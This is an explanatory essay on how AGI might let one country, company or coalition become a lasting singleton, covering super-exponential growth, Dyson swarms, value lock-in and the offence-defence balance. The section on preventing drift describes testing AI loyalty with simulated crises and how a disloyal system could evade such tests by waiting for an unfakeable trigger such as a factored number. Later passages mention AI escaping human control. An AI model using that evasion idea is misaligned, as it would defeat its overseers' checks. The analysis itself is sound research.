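A country might become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if AGI made growth faster than exponential. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. With AGI, a country could use its output to build AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce still more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew, so a country that started ahead could extend its lead. The essay acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

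A simple version of this kind of growth is

d*Y*/d*t* = 0.1*Y*²,

where *Y* is an economy's output and *t* is time in years. The percentage growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy of size 2 starts by growing at 20 per cent a year and an economy of size 1 at 10 per cent. An economy that starts at *Y*₀ has reached

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − 0.1*Y*₀*t*)

after *t* years. After four years, the larger economy stands at 2/0.2 = 10 and the smaller one at 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The ratio between them has risen from 2 to 6, although both economies follow the same equation.

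This result depends on the two economies being separate. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 2 and two rivals start with 1.25 each. If nobody trades, the leader reaches 5 after three years and each rival reaches 2. If the two rivals trade so freely that they grow as one economy, they start at 2.5 and reach 10, twice the leader's output. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing a united rest of the world.

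The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Cutting off trade would be costly, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced computer chips alone depend on specialised work in many countries. But if losing trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader's share of world output would stay the same. Threatening to cut off trade might also win the leader terms that protected its lead, or it could withdraw from trade gradually. An economy that doubles every year or faster soon makes up for a temporary loss.

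The equation also leaves out copying. If the smaller economy could adopt the leader's methods fast enough to grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio would stay at 2. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed. Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to its argument. The leader's firms would have a strong incentive to spread the technology themselves, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are abroad. An American company might earn a great deal by having its AI systems teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, but the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made the United States richer.

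A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects espionage to become much harder once AI systems do the sensitive research, because few people will know the secrets. This is a fair answer to the worry about spies, but companies could still spread the technology by selling it. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo recalls that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out.

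The equation also has no resource ceiling. In the example, it gives the larger economy infinite output after five years, which is impossible. If neither economy can grow beyond 10, the larger one reaches the limit in year four and the smaller one in year nine, and they are equal again. To keep an advantage, the leader would have to use its lead to acquire something lasting before the smaller economy catches up. If in year four the two economies divided unclaimed territory in proportion to their output, the larger one would get about six sevenths of it.

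A bloc of countries that outgrew the rest might split. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

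### Taking the Sun's energy first

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A group could collect much of the rest with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. Machines would mine asteroids to make the panels, which would power more mining.

Suppose the total area of the swarm's panels doubles every year. If it starts at one square kilometre, the swarm surrounds the Sun at Earth's distance after 58 years. Ten years before that, it covers only a thousandth of the final area, but it already gathers about two million times as much sunlight as falls on Earth.

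In this race, a head start matters even if growth is only exponential. A rival that starts five years late with the same equipment has 1/32 as many panels as the leader while both swarms keep growing. When they run out of room, the leader holds about 97 per cent of the area. To match the leader, the rival would have to start with 32 times as many panels. A country with a modest economy on Earth might therefore overtake the largest one by starting first.

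But a group is unlikely to get five years to itself. Any rival with the same technology would have a strong reason to start at once, and a large industry in space would be hard to hide for long. Thin panels are also fragile, so a rival on Earth might wreck a new swarm cheaply with debris. A latecomer could also shade the first swarm by placing its own panels closer to the Sun. The two sides might then keep building further inward until the panels got too hot to work. Nobody has built a factory in space that can copy itself, so a doubling time of one year is a guess.

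Forethought leaves open whether the solar system's resources would go to a single winner. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the resources, especially if other countries realised that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent.

To become a singleton, a group that owned most of the Sun's energy would still have to prevent others from building weapons that could threaten it or from leaving to gather strength elsewhere. With 97 per cent of the energy, it would have ample means to do so.

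### Union by agreement

States could also create a singleton voluntarily. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a large majority of the world's economic and military powers setting up an institution together and giving it the power to defend itself. They would not need every state to agree, as long as the others were too weak to resist.

The best time for rivals to make a deal may be before anyone knows who would win a race to superintelligence, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. They expect both sides to prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them.

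A group's values determine how attractive the guarantee is. The religious group should much prefer it if one safe home is enough for them. The welfare group values twice the resources twice as much, so it has no reason to prefer the guarantee to the gamble unless the race would waste resources or might end in disaster.

A bargain between two states would leave the world with two powers at the highest level. They would form a singleton only if they created a common authority strong enough to enforce the terms against both of them and anyone else.

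Even a much smaller step, such as a joint pause in AI development, may be difficult. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that weigh how bad an AI catastrophe would be against what they expect to gain from racing. In one of its four cases, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that if it pauses, the other will risk a catastrophe to win. In a worse case, both race even though they think this will probably end in catastrophe, because they fear a rival's victory more.

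The Baruch Plan was an early attempt at such an agreement. It would have put nuclear technology under an international organisation within the United Nations, but the Soviet Union refused. A commenter on Grace's summary suggests it refused because the communist countries were a minority at the United Nations and could be outvoted. A state may therefore reject such an agreement because it fears the authority it would be joining.

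War could also lead to a union. *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a hypothetical conflict in which advanced beings can prove that they have permanently committed themselves to one side. The winning alliance would never split, and Bostrom regards it as a kind of singleton. He would prefer to reach the same result directly, without the destruction and the risk of extinction.

### After groups have left in different directions

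All these routes become harder once independent groups have left for other stars. A spacecraft with a year's start at 99 per cent of the speed of light would stay ahead of a pursuer at 99.9 per cent for about 110 light-years, and it could settle any suitable star on the way. Hanson expects that once colonists have had a moderate time to develop an oasis, defending it would take far fewer resources than invading it. Conquering scattered colonies could therefore take far more resources than preventing their departure. Weapons that destroy colonies from a distance might be practical, however, so a central power might be able to threaten settlers whose territory it couldn't capture.

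Colonists could still agree by radio to form a union, but a reply from a colony 1,000 light-years away would take 2,000 years to arrive, and enforcement would take even longer. The expansion of the universe would eventually put the most distant groups out of contact.

Dispersal would not prevent a singleton if the groups were already part of one when they left. Their probes could all carry the same laws, and the authority at home could refuse to launch any that didn't. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could maintain enough surveillance to stop others from leaving to settle empty space.

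*Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's claim that a singleton with no more than present human intelligence could take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient, careful about risks to its survival and without opponents. Whoever unites the solar system before anyone leaves it may therefore determine what happens far beyond it.

### Whose values would it have?

A value-driven group is most likely to get a singleton that shares its values if the group is small, wins by itself and controls the machines that do its work. Grace distinguishes the people who work on an AI project from those who control it. Thousands of engineers might build a system while a government or a few executives decide its goals.

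Forethought considers how a single company might become a singleton. Suppose the company has a monopoly on the most advanced AI and uses it to acquire a trillion dollars' worth of machines and factories, which then double every month. Nine months later it owns 512 trillion dollars' worth, more than the roughly 400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought thinks this is possible but unlikely. It estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, although a period of rapid AI self-improvement beforehand could shorten that. The government would also have strong reasons to step in. If it took over the company, the singleton might serve the government's values instead.

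The builders of a superintelligent machine may also fail to give it the goals they intended. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a machine could escape human control and rule in its own right. Its values would then dominate, even if no human group held them.

A coalition is more likely to succeed than a single group if success requires more than half of world output or the consent of most major powers. Its members may share a principle such as democracy, or only a common enemy. Suppose the welfare group and the religious group unite to contain the expanders. They might agree to forbid conquest and guarantee each other's territory, though neither would adopt the other's values.

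The terms each group gets depend on what it could do without the others. A small group can demand a lot if the coalition needs it for a majority, but not once the coalition has won without it. *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a war in which some groups that value things besides growth get good terms by joining the eventual winners early, and permanent commitments make those terms safe.

Some values leave little room for compromise. A religious group that can't tolerate false worship anywhere has to oppose any charter that permits it. Without permanent commitments, a compromise is also less secure than one group's victory, because each founder keeps its own goals and may gain by rewriting the charter once the others are too weak to leave.

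## Could a singleton keep the same values for millions of years?

A singleton's founders can write their values into law, but they can't easily control what later rulers do with the law. If a regime has a 1 per cent chance each year of abandoning its founding values, it has an even chance of still holding them after 69 years. To have an even chance of keeping them for a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about 7 in 10 million, which is about 14,000 times lower. Nothing in history suggests that an institution run by people could get the risk so low. Those who think a future singleton could do it expect machines to do the work that people now do in institutions.

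### Why regimes and creeds have changed

When rulers die, their successors often have different goals. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Yet an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both claims could be true, because a ruler who never aged could still lose power to a coup or an invasion.

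Rulers also depend on people who have aims of their own. A coup needs soldiers or police to help, or at least to stand aside. A popular revolt can succeed even against loyal forces if the rebels are strong enough. Values can change less visibly when officials apply a law or doctrine in ways that suit themselves.

New technology can change which values succeed. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread.

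Outsiders can also bring down a regime. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and Spanish conquistadors and their native allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can weaken a regime without invading it, too. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

A singleton has no outside rivals within reach, but that alone does little to help it last. If death, rebellion, technology and outsiders each have a 1 per cent chance of ending a regime every year, it has even odds of lasting 17 years. Removing the threat from outsiders raises that only to 23 years. To last a million years, a singleton has to deal with every serious cause of change.

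### A record that doesn't decay

There was once little detailed argument for the idea that AI could make a society stable for billions of years. Holden Karnofsky had relied on the idea in a series of essays about why this may be the most important century, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) he admitted that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy". He linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Finnveden and Shulman. Their argument assumes that AGI exists.

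To keep the same values for millions of years, a singleton would first need to preserve a detailed specification of them. Writing records too little to do this well. Nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about moral problems that new technologies have raised. With AGI, a group could instead preserve a whole mind, perhaps a digital emulation of a human brain or an artificial mind that had spent a long time discussing unusual cases with the founders. Later officials could ask it new questions. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

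Extra copies protect the record against small errors. Suppose three copies of the mind answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, and the chance of that is

3 × (10^-6)^2 × (1 − 10^-6) + (10^-6)^3 ≈ 3 × 10^-12,

or about 3 in a trillion. If officials asked a million questions a year for a million years, they would get about three wrong answers. With five copies, they would probably get none.

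These figures depend on the copies making errors independently. If something misleads every copy at once one time in a billion, officials get about 1,000 wrong answers over the same period, however many copies they consult. Stray radiation or a worn-out chip will rarely affect two copies in the same way, but an argument that persuades one copy may well persuade them all.

Larger accidents, such as a meteorite hitting a data centre, can destroy all the data in one place, but the group can keep copies in many places and replace any that it loses. It also has to maintain its hardware because, as Finnveden notes in a forum discussion, error correction won't help if a hard drive loses all its magnetism. With these precautions, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could erase the record.

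### Agents that act on the record

A singleton that preserved its values would still need someone to act on them. It could leave this work to AGI systems if it could make them share its goals. Nobody yet knows how to make them do so reliably, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution would face an easier problem than AI developers usually do. Its systems would only need to be about as capable as humans. It could ban less trustworthy AI systems that might compete with them, so it could use safety checks that were slow and wasteful. Its systems' goals also wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly, because the founders might accept a slightly inaccurate copy of their values if the alternative was to rely on many generations of human heirs.

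The institution faces this easier problem only once it is dominant. If it became dominant by winning a race to build AI, it had to trust its systems earlier, when checking them slowly might have made it lose.

### Preventing drift

Agents that start with the right goals still have to learn about the world, and learning may change what they want. If an AGI system kept its goals in a separate file, the institution could protect that file. But human values seem to be spread across many intuitions, habits and patterns of thought, and an AGI system's values might be too.

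*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several ways to prevent drift. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no time to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. The briefing might influence the copy's answer, so officials could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the matter. Some copies could also advise on how to brief the others.

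For routine work, the institution could keep resetting its systems to a thoroughly tested state. Resetting would ruin work that needs long experience. An AI engineer might spend years on a new design, for example, while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each part. The copies might not follow every detail, but they would only have to notice anything dangerous. Where drift is random, systems with slightly different backgrounds could judge a question independently and take a majority vote.

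The institution could also test loyalty by simulating a crisis and watching what a system did. It could inspect the system's internal computations too, and treat any attempt to work out whether the crisis was real as a warning sign. But a disloyal system might wait for a signal that the testers couldn't fake, such as the prime factors of one particular enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. The institution might then have to supervise a system closely whenever it met something that no test could have included. Whatever corrupted the system might also corrupt the testers, although a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and have everyone reset.

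Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, though they say they can't identify and exclude every possible source. Voting removes random errors and resetting removes changes that build up over time, but a flaw in the original mind would remain after every reset.

### Surviving nature and rivals

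Ord estimates that there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural disasters will cause human extinction or permanent collapse this century. That is about one in a million per year, slightly above the limit of 7 in 10 million. If the risk stayed the same, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years.

A singleton run by machines should be much hardier. Asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because dust blocks sunlight for years, killing the plants that people and animals depend on. Machines could survive on nuclear power or stored fuel, and biological diseases wouldn't affect them. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, so to last longer, a singleton would probably have to settle other star systems. Its branches might be too far apart to consult one another,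 but they could all carry the same rules for settling differences if they met again.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that the singleton could also withstand rivals, assuming it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. In the extreme case, it could assign a loyal AI system to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would be under 1 per cent of that output. The argument for total surveillance therefore relies on much cheaper computing or a much richer world, and the authors expect AGI to help bring about both.

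They think far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, or escape to unclaimed space. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A highly centralised world might have a weakness that let one attack cause damage everywhere, which would be another kind of shared error.

### Feasible, but is it likely?

All this concerns what is feasible, not what is likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think their arguments about preserving information and resisting disruption are solid, but they are less sure about building loyal agents and keeping them loyal. They are most confident that a civilisation could keep its values for millions of years if it stayed on Earth, because it could simply stop changing.

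They also grant some exceptions. The singleton might encounter a more powerful alien civilization, but the best models they know of suggest this will take billions of years, so it hardly affects whether a regime could last a million. Usable resources will eventually run out, and a physical event might disrupt the whole universe, although standard cosmology predicts none. Some values can't be locked in at all, because they include an objection to being locked in or require ways of making decisions that can't stay stable.

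Some groups would have more reason than others to work to keep their values stable. Finnveden expects groups that always want more resources to guard carefully against drift, because most resources are far out in space. The welfare group is one such group. A group that cared much less about the distant future might decide that stability wasn't worth the effort.

Even rulers who care only about their own lifetimes might start the process of lock-in. AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that a person would live through many upheavals, and rulers would need unusually stable institutions just to stay safe. Once they had built these, making them much more stable might take little extra effort. However, *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they couldn't later change.

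Rulers wouldn't have to secure their power for millions of years all at once. MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk of failure were 5 per cent in each period, the government would have a 42 per cent chance of surviving 17 periods, or more than a million years. If the risk also halved from one period to the next, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever. With a constant risk of 5 per cent per decade, it would have practically no chance of lasting even 10,000 years. A government might therefore start with quite ordinary security and still last extremely long, but only if it kept reducing its annual risk of failure.

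### Choosing one's successors

MacAskill's account of how values could persist overlaps with the argument for AGI-run institutions. A country with unrivalled power could give an AGI system a constitution to enforce, store copies of the system in many places, and use the original to check later versions. A less powerful country could do the same within its own borders, and two countries might enforce a treaty similarly.

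He adds that rulers might not die. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the leadership, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also stop ageing, so those who held power when AGI arrived could keep it indefinitely.

Rulers who did accept death could design their successors. Most new beings would probably be AI systems, whose preferences their makers could choose, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's too. A dictator wouldn't have to watch citizens who had been designed never to rebel. Even without a dictator, a society might design each generation to share the moral views of the last, and so lose the new ideas that come from children who disagree with their parents.

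People might also alter themselves. MacAskill imagines a zealot who makes himself permanently certain that his religion is true, or a political extremist who makes her loyalty to a party irrevocable. Social pressure could lead ordinary people to do something similar. A person might choose to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey, and would then have little reason to undo the change.

The religious group could use this method to remove the risk that its descendants will stop believing. Before altering themselves, its theologians should decide whether a faith that nobody can doubt is the faith the group set out to preserve.

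### How much might this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. In the simplest case, the future is equally likely to be excellent or worthless. The expected variance would then fall by a third if there were a one-in-three chance that events this century would settle which it will be. It would fall by the same amount if events were certain to shift the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction.

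MacAskill gives no calculation for the estimate, which is a judgement that depends on several others. He thinks AGI will probably arrive this century, citing Metaculus forecasts that, when he wrote, put the chance at 90 per cent by 2100. He thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI will cause explosive growth in technology and industry, and fairly likely that this will concentrate power. He also thinks that people who can entrench their power usually try to, and that the first distribution of star systems might last even if nobody tried to entrench it. In a forum summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better?*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within 10 years at over one in three. Anyone who doubts the explosive growth has reason to expect that less of the long-term future will be settled this century.

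A commenter on the summary suggests that most of these details are unnecessary. Changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in values, so values should change more slowly once these stabilise. This is plausible, but even slow change could add up over millions of years. If the yearly risk of a regime losing its values fell from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, it would have a 50 per cent chance of keeping them for about 7,000 years.

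### Does immortality keep values stable?

Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that lasting indefinitely doesn't guarantee stable values. He was responding to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, not to the later Forethought essay. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, he points out, yet their values often change a great deal. People's values also change during their lives. Software never dies of old age, but old programs gradually stop working, which programmers call "rot". Hanson also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part that learning couldn't affect.

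Hanson's examples show that a long life isn't enough to keep values stable. They are weaker evidence against the proposals in *AGI and Lock-in*, which are meant to work even if values aren't separate from the rest of the mind. No firm can consult a perfect copy of its founder before each decision, or return its managers every morning to the state they were in when it hired them. But nobody has tested these methods over long periods, so the examples are still a good reason to doubt any claim that stability would be easy.

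Hanson also thinks MacAskill's takeover scenario requires a single AI system to outgrow the rest of the world very quickly, which Hanson considers unlikely. This objection applies to only one way of forming a singleton, and has little bearing on how long a singleton formed by agreement would keep its values. He adds that any power on Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. He is right that such a regime might not last for ever, but it could still last about a billion years.

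### Old values in new situations

A value system can fail when the world around it changes, even if its rules stay the same, much as a program can fail without any change to its code. The religious group may have a perfect record of a rule to pray at dawn, but it still has to decide what the rule means on a spacecraft. If believers can copy their minds, it must also decide whether each copy needs its own baptism. The founders never answered these questions, and a small difference between two branches of the faith might grow with each later ruling.

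Restored copies of the founders could answer such questions, but they might disagree, or their answers might depend on what they had learned first. A cautious institution could then choose a tolerable answer and keep its systems out of situations where the dilemma arises. The order would then remain stable, though perhaps not quite faithful to what its founders wanted.

Values that were once compatible can also come into conflict. A regime might want to keep power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led the people to want a different regime, the existing one would have to give up one of these aims. Even with a perfect record of its founders' values, it couldn't tell which one to give up unless the founders had ranked them.

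### Factions among the rulers

Identical rulers may still fight one another. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people have partly selfish goals, so each copy of a human brain might pursue its own happiness. A government run by copies of Stalin could easily split, since each copy would want to be in charge and would know how the others were likely to seek power. Artificial agents designed to care only about the institution's goals might avoid this problem, but no one currently knows how to build them.

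A coalition has a harder task, because its founders disagreed from the start. The welfare group and the religious group could appoint AI systems to enforce their compromise, but each would have reason to influence how those systems interpreted it. Without openly attacking the charter, either group could argue for its preferred reading in every unclear case, and after thousands of rulings the charter might mean something the other group would never have agreed to.

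### What if careful thinkers end up agreeing?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that institutions willing to do ambitious moral philosophy might end up behaving in much the same way. This could happen if some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and careful reasoning tends to discover them. Only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could then keep their different values. It would matter less which group formed the singleton, as long as it was willing to keep investigating moral questions.

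A singleton may have little reason to reconsider its values. MacAskill points out that moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator need never hear an opposing view. In his book, he proposes a "long reflection", a period of safety in which people could spend centuries working out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. Hanson doubts that deliberation has changed values much in the past. He also warns that a central power strong enough to protect the reflection and limit competition could itself stop values from changing. MacAskill acknowledges part of this difficulty in a passage Hanson quotes, saying that people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. It remains unclear how people could make an authority strong enough to protect the debate but unable to end it.

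### Can a regime survive if it forbids inquiry?

A singleton could try to avoid drift by banning any reasoning that might change its values. If that wasn't enough, it could halt technological progress and social change, so that its founders' instructions always applied. With no rivals on Earth, it might last millions of years like this if it already had the technology to survive a major natural disaster.

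Over longer periods, stopping research becomes dangerous. A regime that stopped before it could travel between stars would probably end when the Earth became uninhabitable. It could wait to stop until it had interstellar spacecraft, but it would have to judge correctly that it already knew everything it would ever need. It might also rely on a less capable kind of AI for its more stable goals, and it would then have to prevent anyone from inventing a better kind.

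Japan suppressed guns almost completely while it was isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A singleton that gave up research might be just as safe until aliens arrived, but then it might not have time to rearm.

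## When is territory cheaper to defend than to conquer?

Unless a singleton forbids conquest, the welfare group must make its thirty systems too costly to take. How much it must spend depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance for war on land as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If it takes a $3 billion army to defeat a $1 billion army, the balance is 3 to 1. The *k* in the earlier arithmetic was a ratio of this kind.

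### A different ratio for every war

The main criticism of the idea is that there is no single ratio between the resources needed to attack and to defend. An essay on the blog The Course Correct illustrates this with three invented countries, one of plains, one of mountains and one with a long coast. For the plains country, seizing half of the mountain country takes three times the resources needed to defend it. Seizing all of it might take only as many resources as defending it, because a small population can't cover the whole territory. Attacking the exposed coast might take half the resources needed to defend it. The ratio changes with the attacker's aim and the terrain, even when the weapons stay the same.

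Whether territory is cheaper to defend than to conquer also depends on who attacks. Suppose the mountain country has trained its forces mainly for attack and the plains lie open, so that the plains country has to spend six times as much as its neighbour to stop an invasion. If the plains country attacks instead, it has to spend only three times as much. The mountain country has the advantage in both roles, but its advantage is twice as large when it attacks. Both countries therefore have reason to strike first, even though the mountain country is hard to invade.

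Some theorists tried to classify weapons as favouring attack or defence, on the grounds that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) reviews the objections. Keir Lieber points out that defenders need mobility to reinforce a threatened point, that attackers need firepower to break through one, and that even a fixed fortress frees troops to attack elsewhere. Stephen Biddle and others would also take into account how skilfully an army uses its weapons. Blagden concludes that whether a technology favours attack or defence depends on where it is used. For example, Admiral Nelson's navy controlled the sea but was of little use for attacking Paris.

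The ratio is still useful for a particular attacker with a particular aim. But the criticism weakens any general claim that the first owners of territory will keep it because defending it takes few resources. That would have to be true against every attacker likely to want the territory. A high average ratio isn't enough, since a group may lose its territory after a single defeat.

### How much must a defender spend?

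Suppose that an attacker who spends *a* against a defender who spends *d* wins with probability

p = a / (a + θd),

where θ (theta) is the defender's advantage. When θ is 1, the side that spends twice as much is twice as likely to win. Gordon Tullock introduced that version in 1980, and the economist Michelle Garfinkel (2004), in *On The Stability Of Group Formation*, describes it as the one that researchers on conflict use most.

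If the territory is worth V to the attacker, its expected profit is the chance of winning times V, minus what it spends:

aV / (a + θd) − a = a(V − a − θd) / (a + θd).

The attacker's expected gain is positive only if a + θd is less than V. Once θd reaches V, the attacker loses on average however much it spends. The defender can therefore deter an attack by spending V/θ. For a prize worth 100, that is 100 when θ is 1, 10 when θ is 10, and 1 when θ is 100.

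This threshold depends on the value of the prize, not on the attacker's total resources. In the earlier arithmetic, the welfare group had to match all the resources the expanders could commit. Here, even an attacker with a hundred times more resources has no reason to attack, because it would spend more than it could expect to gain.

That reassurance holds only while the attacker has other uses for its resources. Expanders who can still send probes to empty stars give up new systems whenever they build a warship instead. Once no empty stars remain, building a warship means giving up almost nothing they want, so they may as well attack even at bad odds. The earlier calculation then applies to the welfare group again, and the amount it must spend on defence rises with the expanders' resources.

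A defender may also do better not to deter an attack completely. If the territory is worth 100 to the defender as well and θ is 1, full deterrence requires spending 100, which leaves the defender with nothing. It does better to spend 25. The attacker's most profitable reply is also to spend 25, so each side has an even chance of winning, and the defender's expected return is 50 minus the 25 it spent, or 25. When θ is 2 or more, the defender does best to deter the attack completely, and when θ is 10, it keeps 90 of its 100.

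Deterrence becomes worthwhile at a lower θ for an owner who values the territory more than the attacker does. If it is worth ten times as much to the owner, full deterrence is the best choice whenever θ is at least 0.2. The religious group might be in this position, since its shrines are worth little to anyone else. All this assumes that the owner arms first and that the attacker knows what it faces, because hidden forces can't deter an attacker, even if they might defeat it.

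*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes heavy arms and the wars that still occur are large. When attack has a great advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller, shorter and less destructive. A value-driven group that cared only about its average wealth might therefore prefer very easy attack to moderately easy attack, but a group that needed to keep a particular territory would gain little from shorter wars.

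The defender can also make the territory less attractive. If it can destroy 90 per cent of the prize before the attacker takes it, V falls from 100 to 10, and the defence it needs falls tenfold, to 10, 1 or 0.1. The attacker must believe that the defender would do this after losing the fight, when it would gain nothing by it. Machines programmed in advance to destroy the territory might make the threat believable, but they could also do so by accident. The welfare group could rig its factories to explode and spare the homes, but it couldn't do much about the star, whose energy may be most of what the attacker wants.

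### When both sides build up

The defender's advantage can change simply because both sides spend more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this with a model of a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of several points along a border, and the defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its forces evenly. Only so many troops can fight at one point before they get in each other's way. Troops behind cover have an advantage, so the attacker has to lose some multiple of the defending force at that point to get through. An old military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs local superiority of three to one.

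Suppose there are ten points, each with room for one army, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. The results with equal forces are as follows.

| Armies on each side | Defending force at each point | Force that gets through at each point attacked | Total that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
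| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

As both sides add forces, the attacker benefits at first because it can send all its extra forces to thinly held places. Further additions help the defender, because it no longer has any thinly held places. With five armies on each side, no attack gets through. A much more complicated model by Biddle and his colleagues, with several dozen parameters, gives the same pattern.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find that in software, too, greater effort by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. Automated searches for flaws might therefore help attackers for a while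 and defenders in the end, provided that programmers don't add new flaws faster than defenders find the old ones.

The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover everything, which may not be possible against missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, and every missile that gets past them hits the ship. To keep the expected number of hits below one, the ship needs about seven interceptors per missile against 100 missiles, and about ten per missile against 1,000. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides build up, unless the defender can fill the sky with so many interceptors that nothing gets past. That seems doubtful, because the interceptors would interfere with one another.

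So a general rise in wealth could make a region's borders easier to hold while making everything behind them easier to destroy.

### Distance and borders

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1962 that a power's strength declines with distance from home, an idea Blagden also relies on. An army far from home has to use some of its resources on ships, fuel and guarded supply lines instead of fighting. Suppose an attacker's strength halves with every 1,000 kilometres. At 3,000 kilometres, each unit of resources it uses has an eighth of the effect it would have at home, so θ is eight times as high. A defender who would need 100 units to deter a neighbour needs only 12.5 to deter an equally well-resourced attacker at that distance.

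An attacker can overcome this decline in strength with distance. In 1982 Britain retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina, although the islands are nearly 13,000 kilometres from Britain and about 500 kilometres from Argentina's coast. An attacker can also move closer before it attacks. If the expanders conquer the systems next to the welfare group, they can attack from there, so a distant group's safety depends partly on whether its neighbours can hold out. Strength may decline at a different rate between stars, since a craft that coasts through empty space needs no supply line on the way.

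Distance can also weaken the defender, because a group with scattered territory has to send help a long way to its own outposts. It can avoid this by gathering its holdings into a cluster, meaning one group's connected territory and resources, separated from those of other groups by distance or a border.

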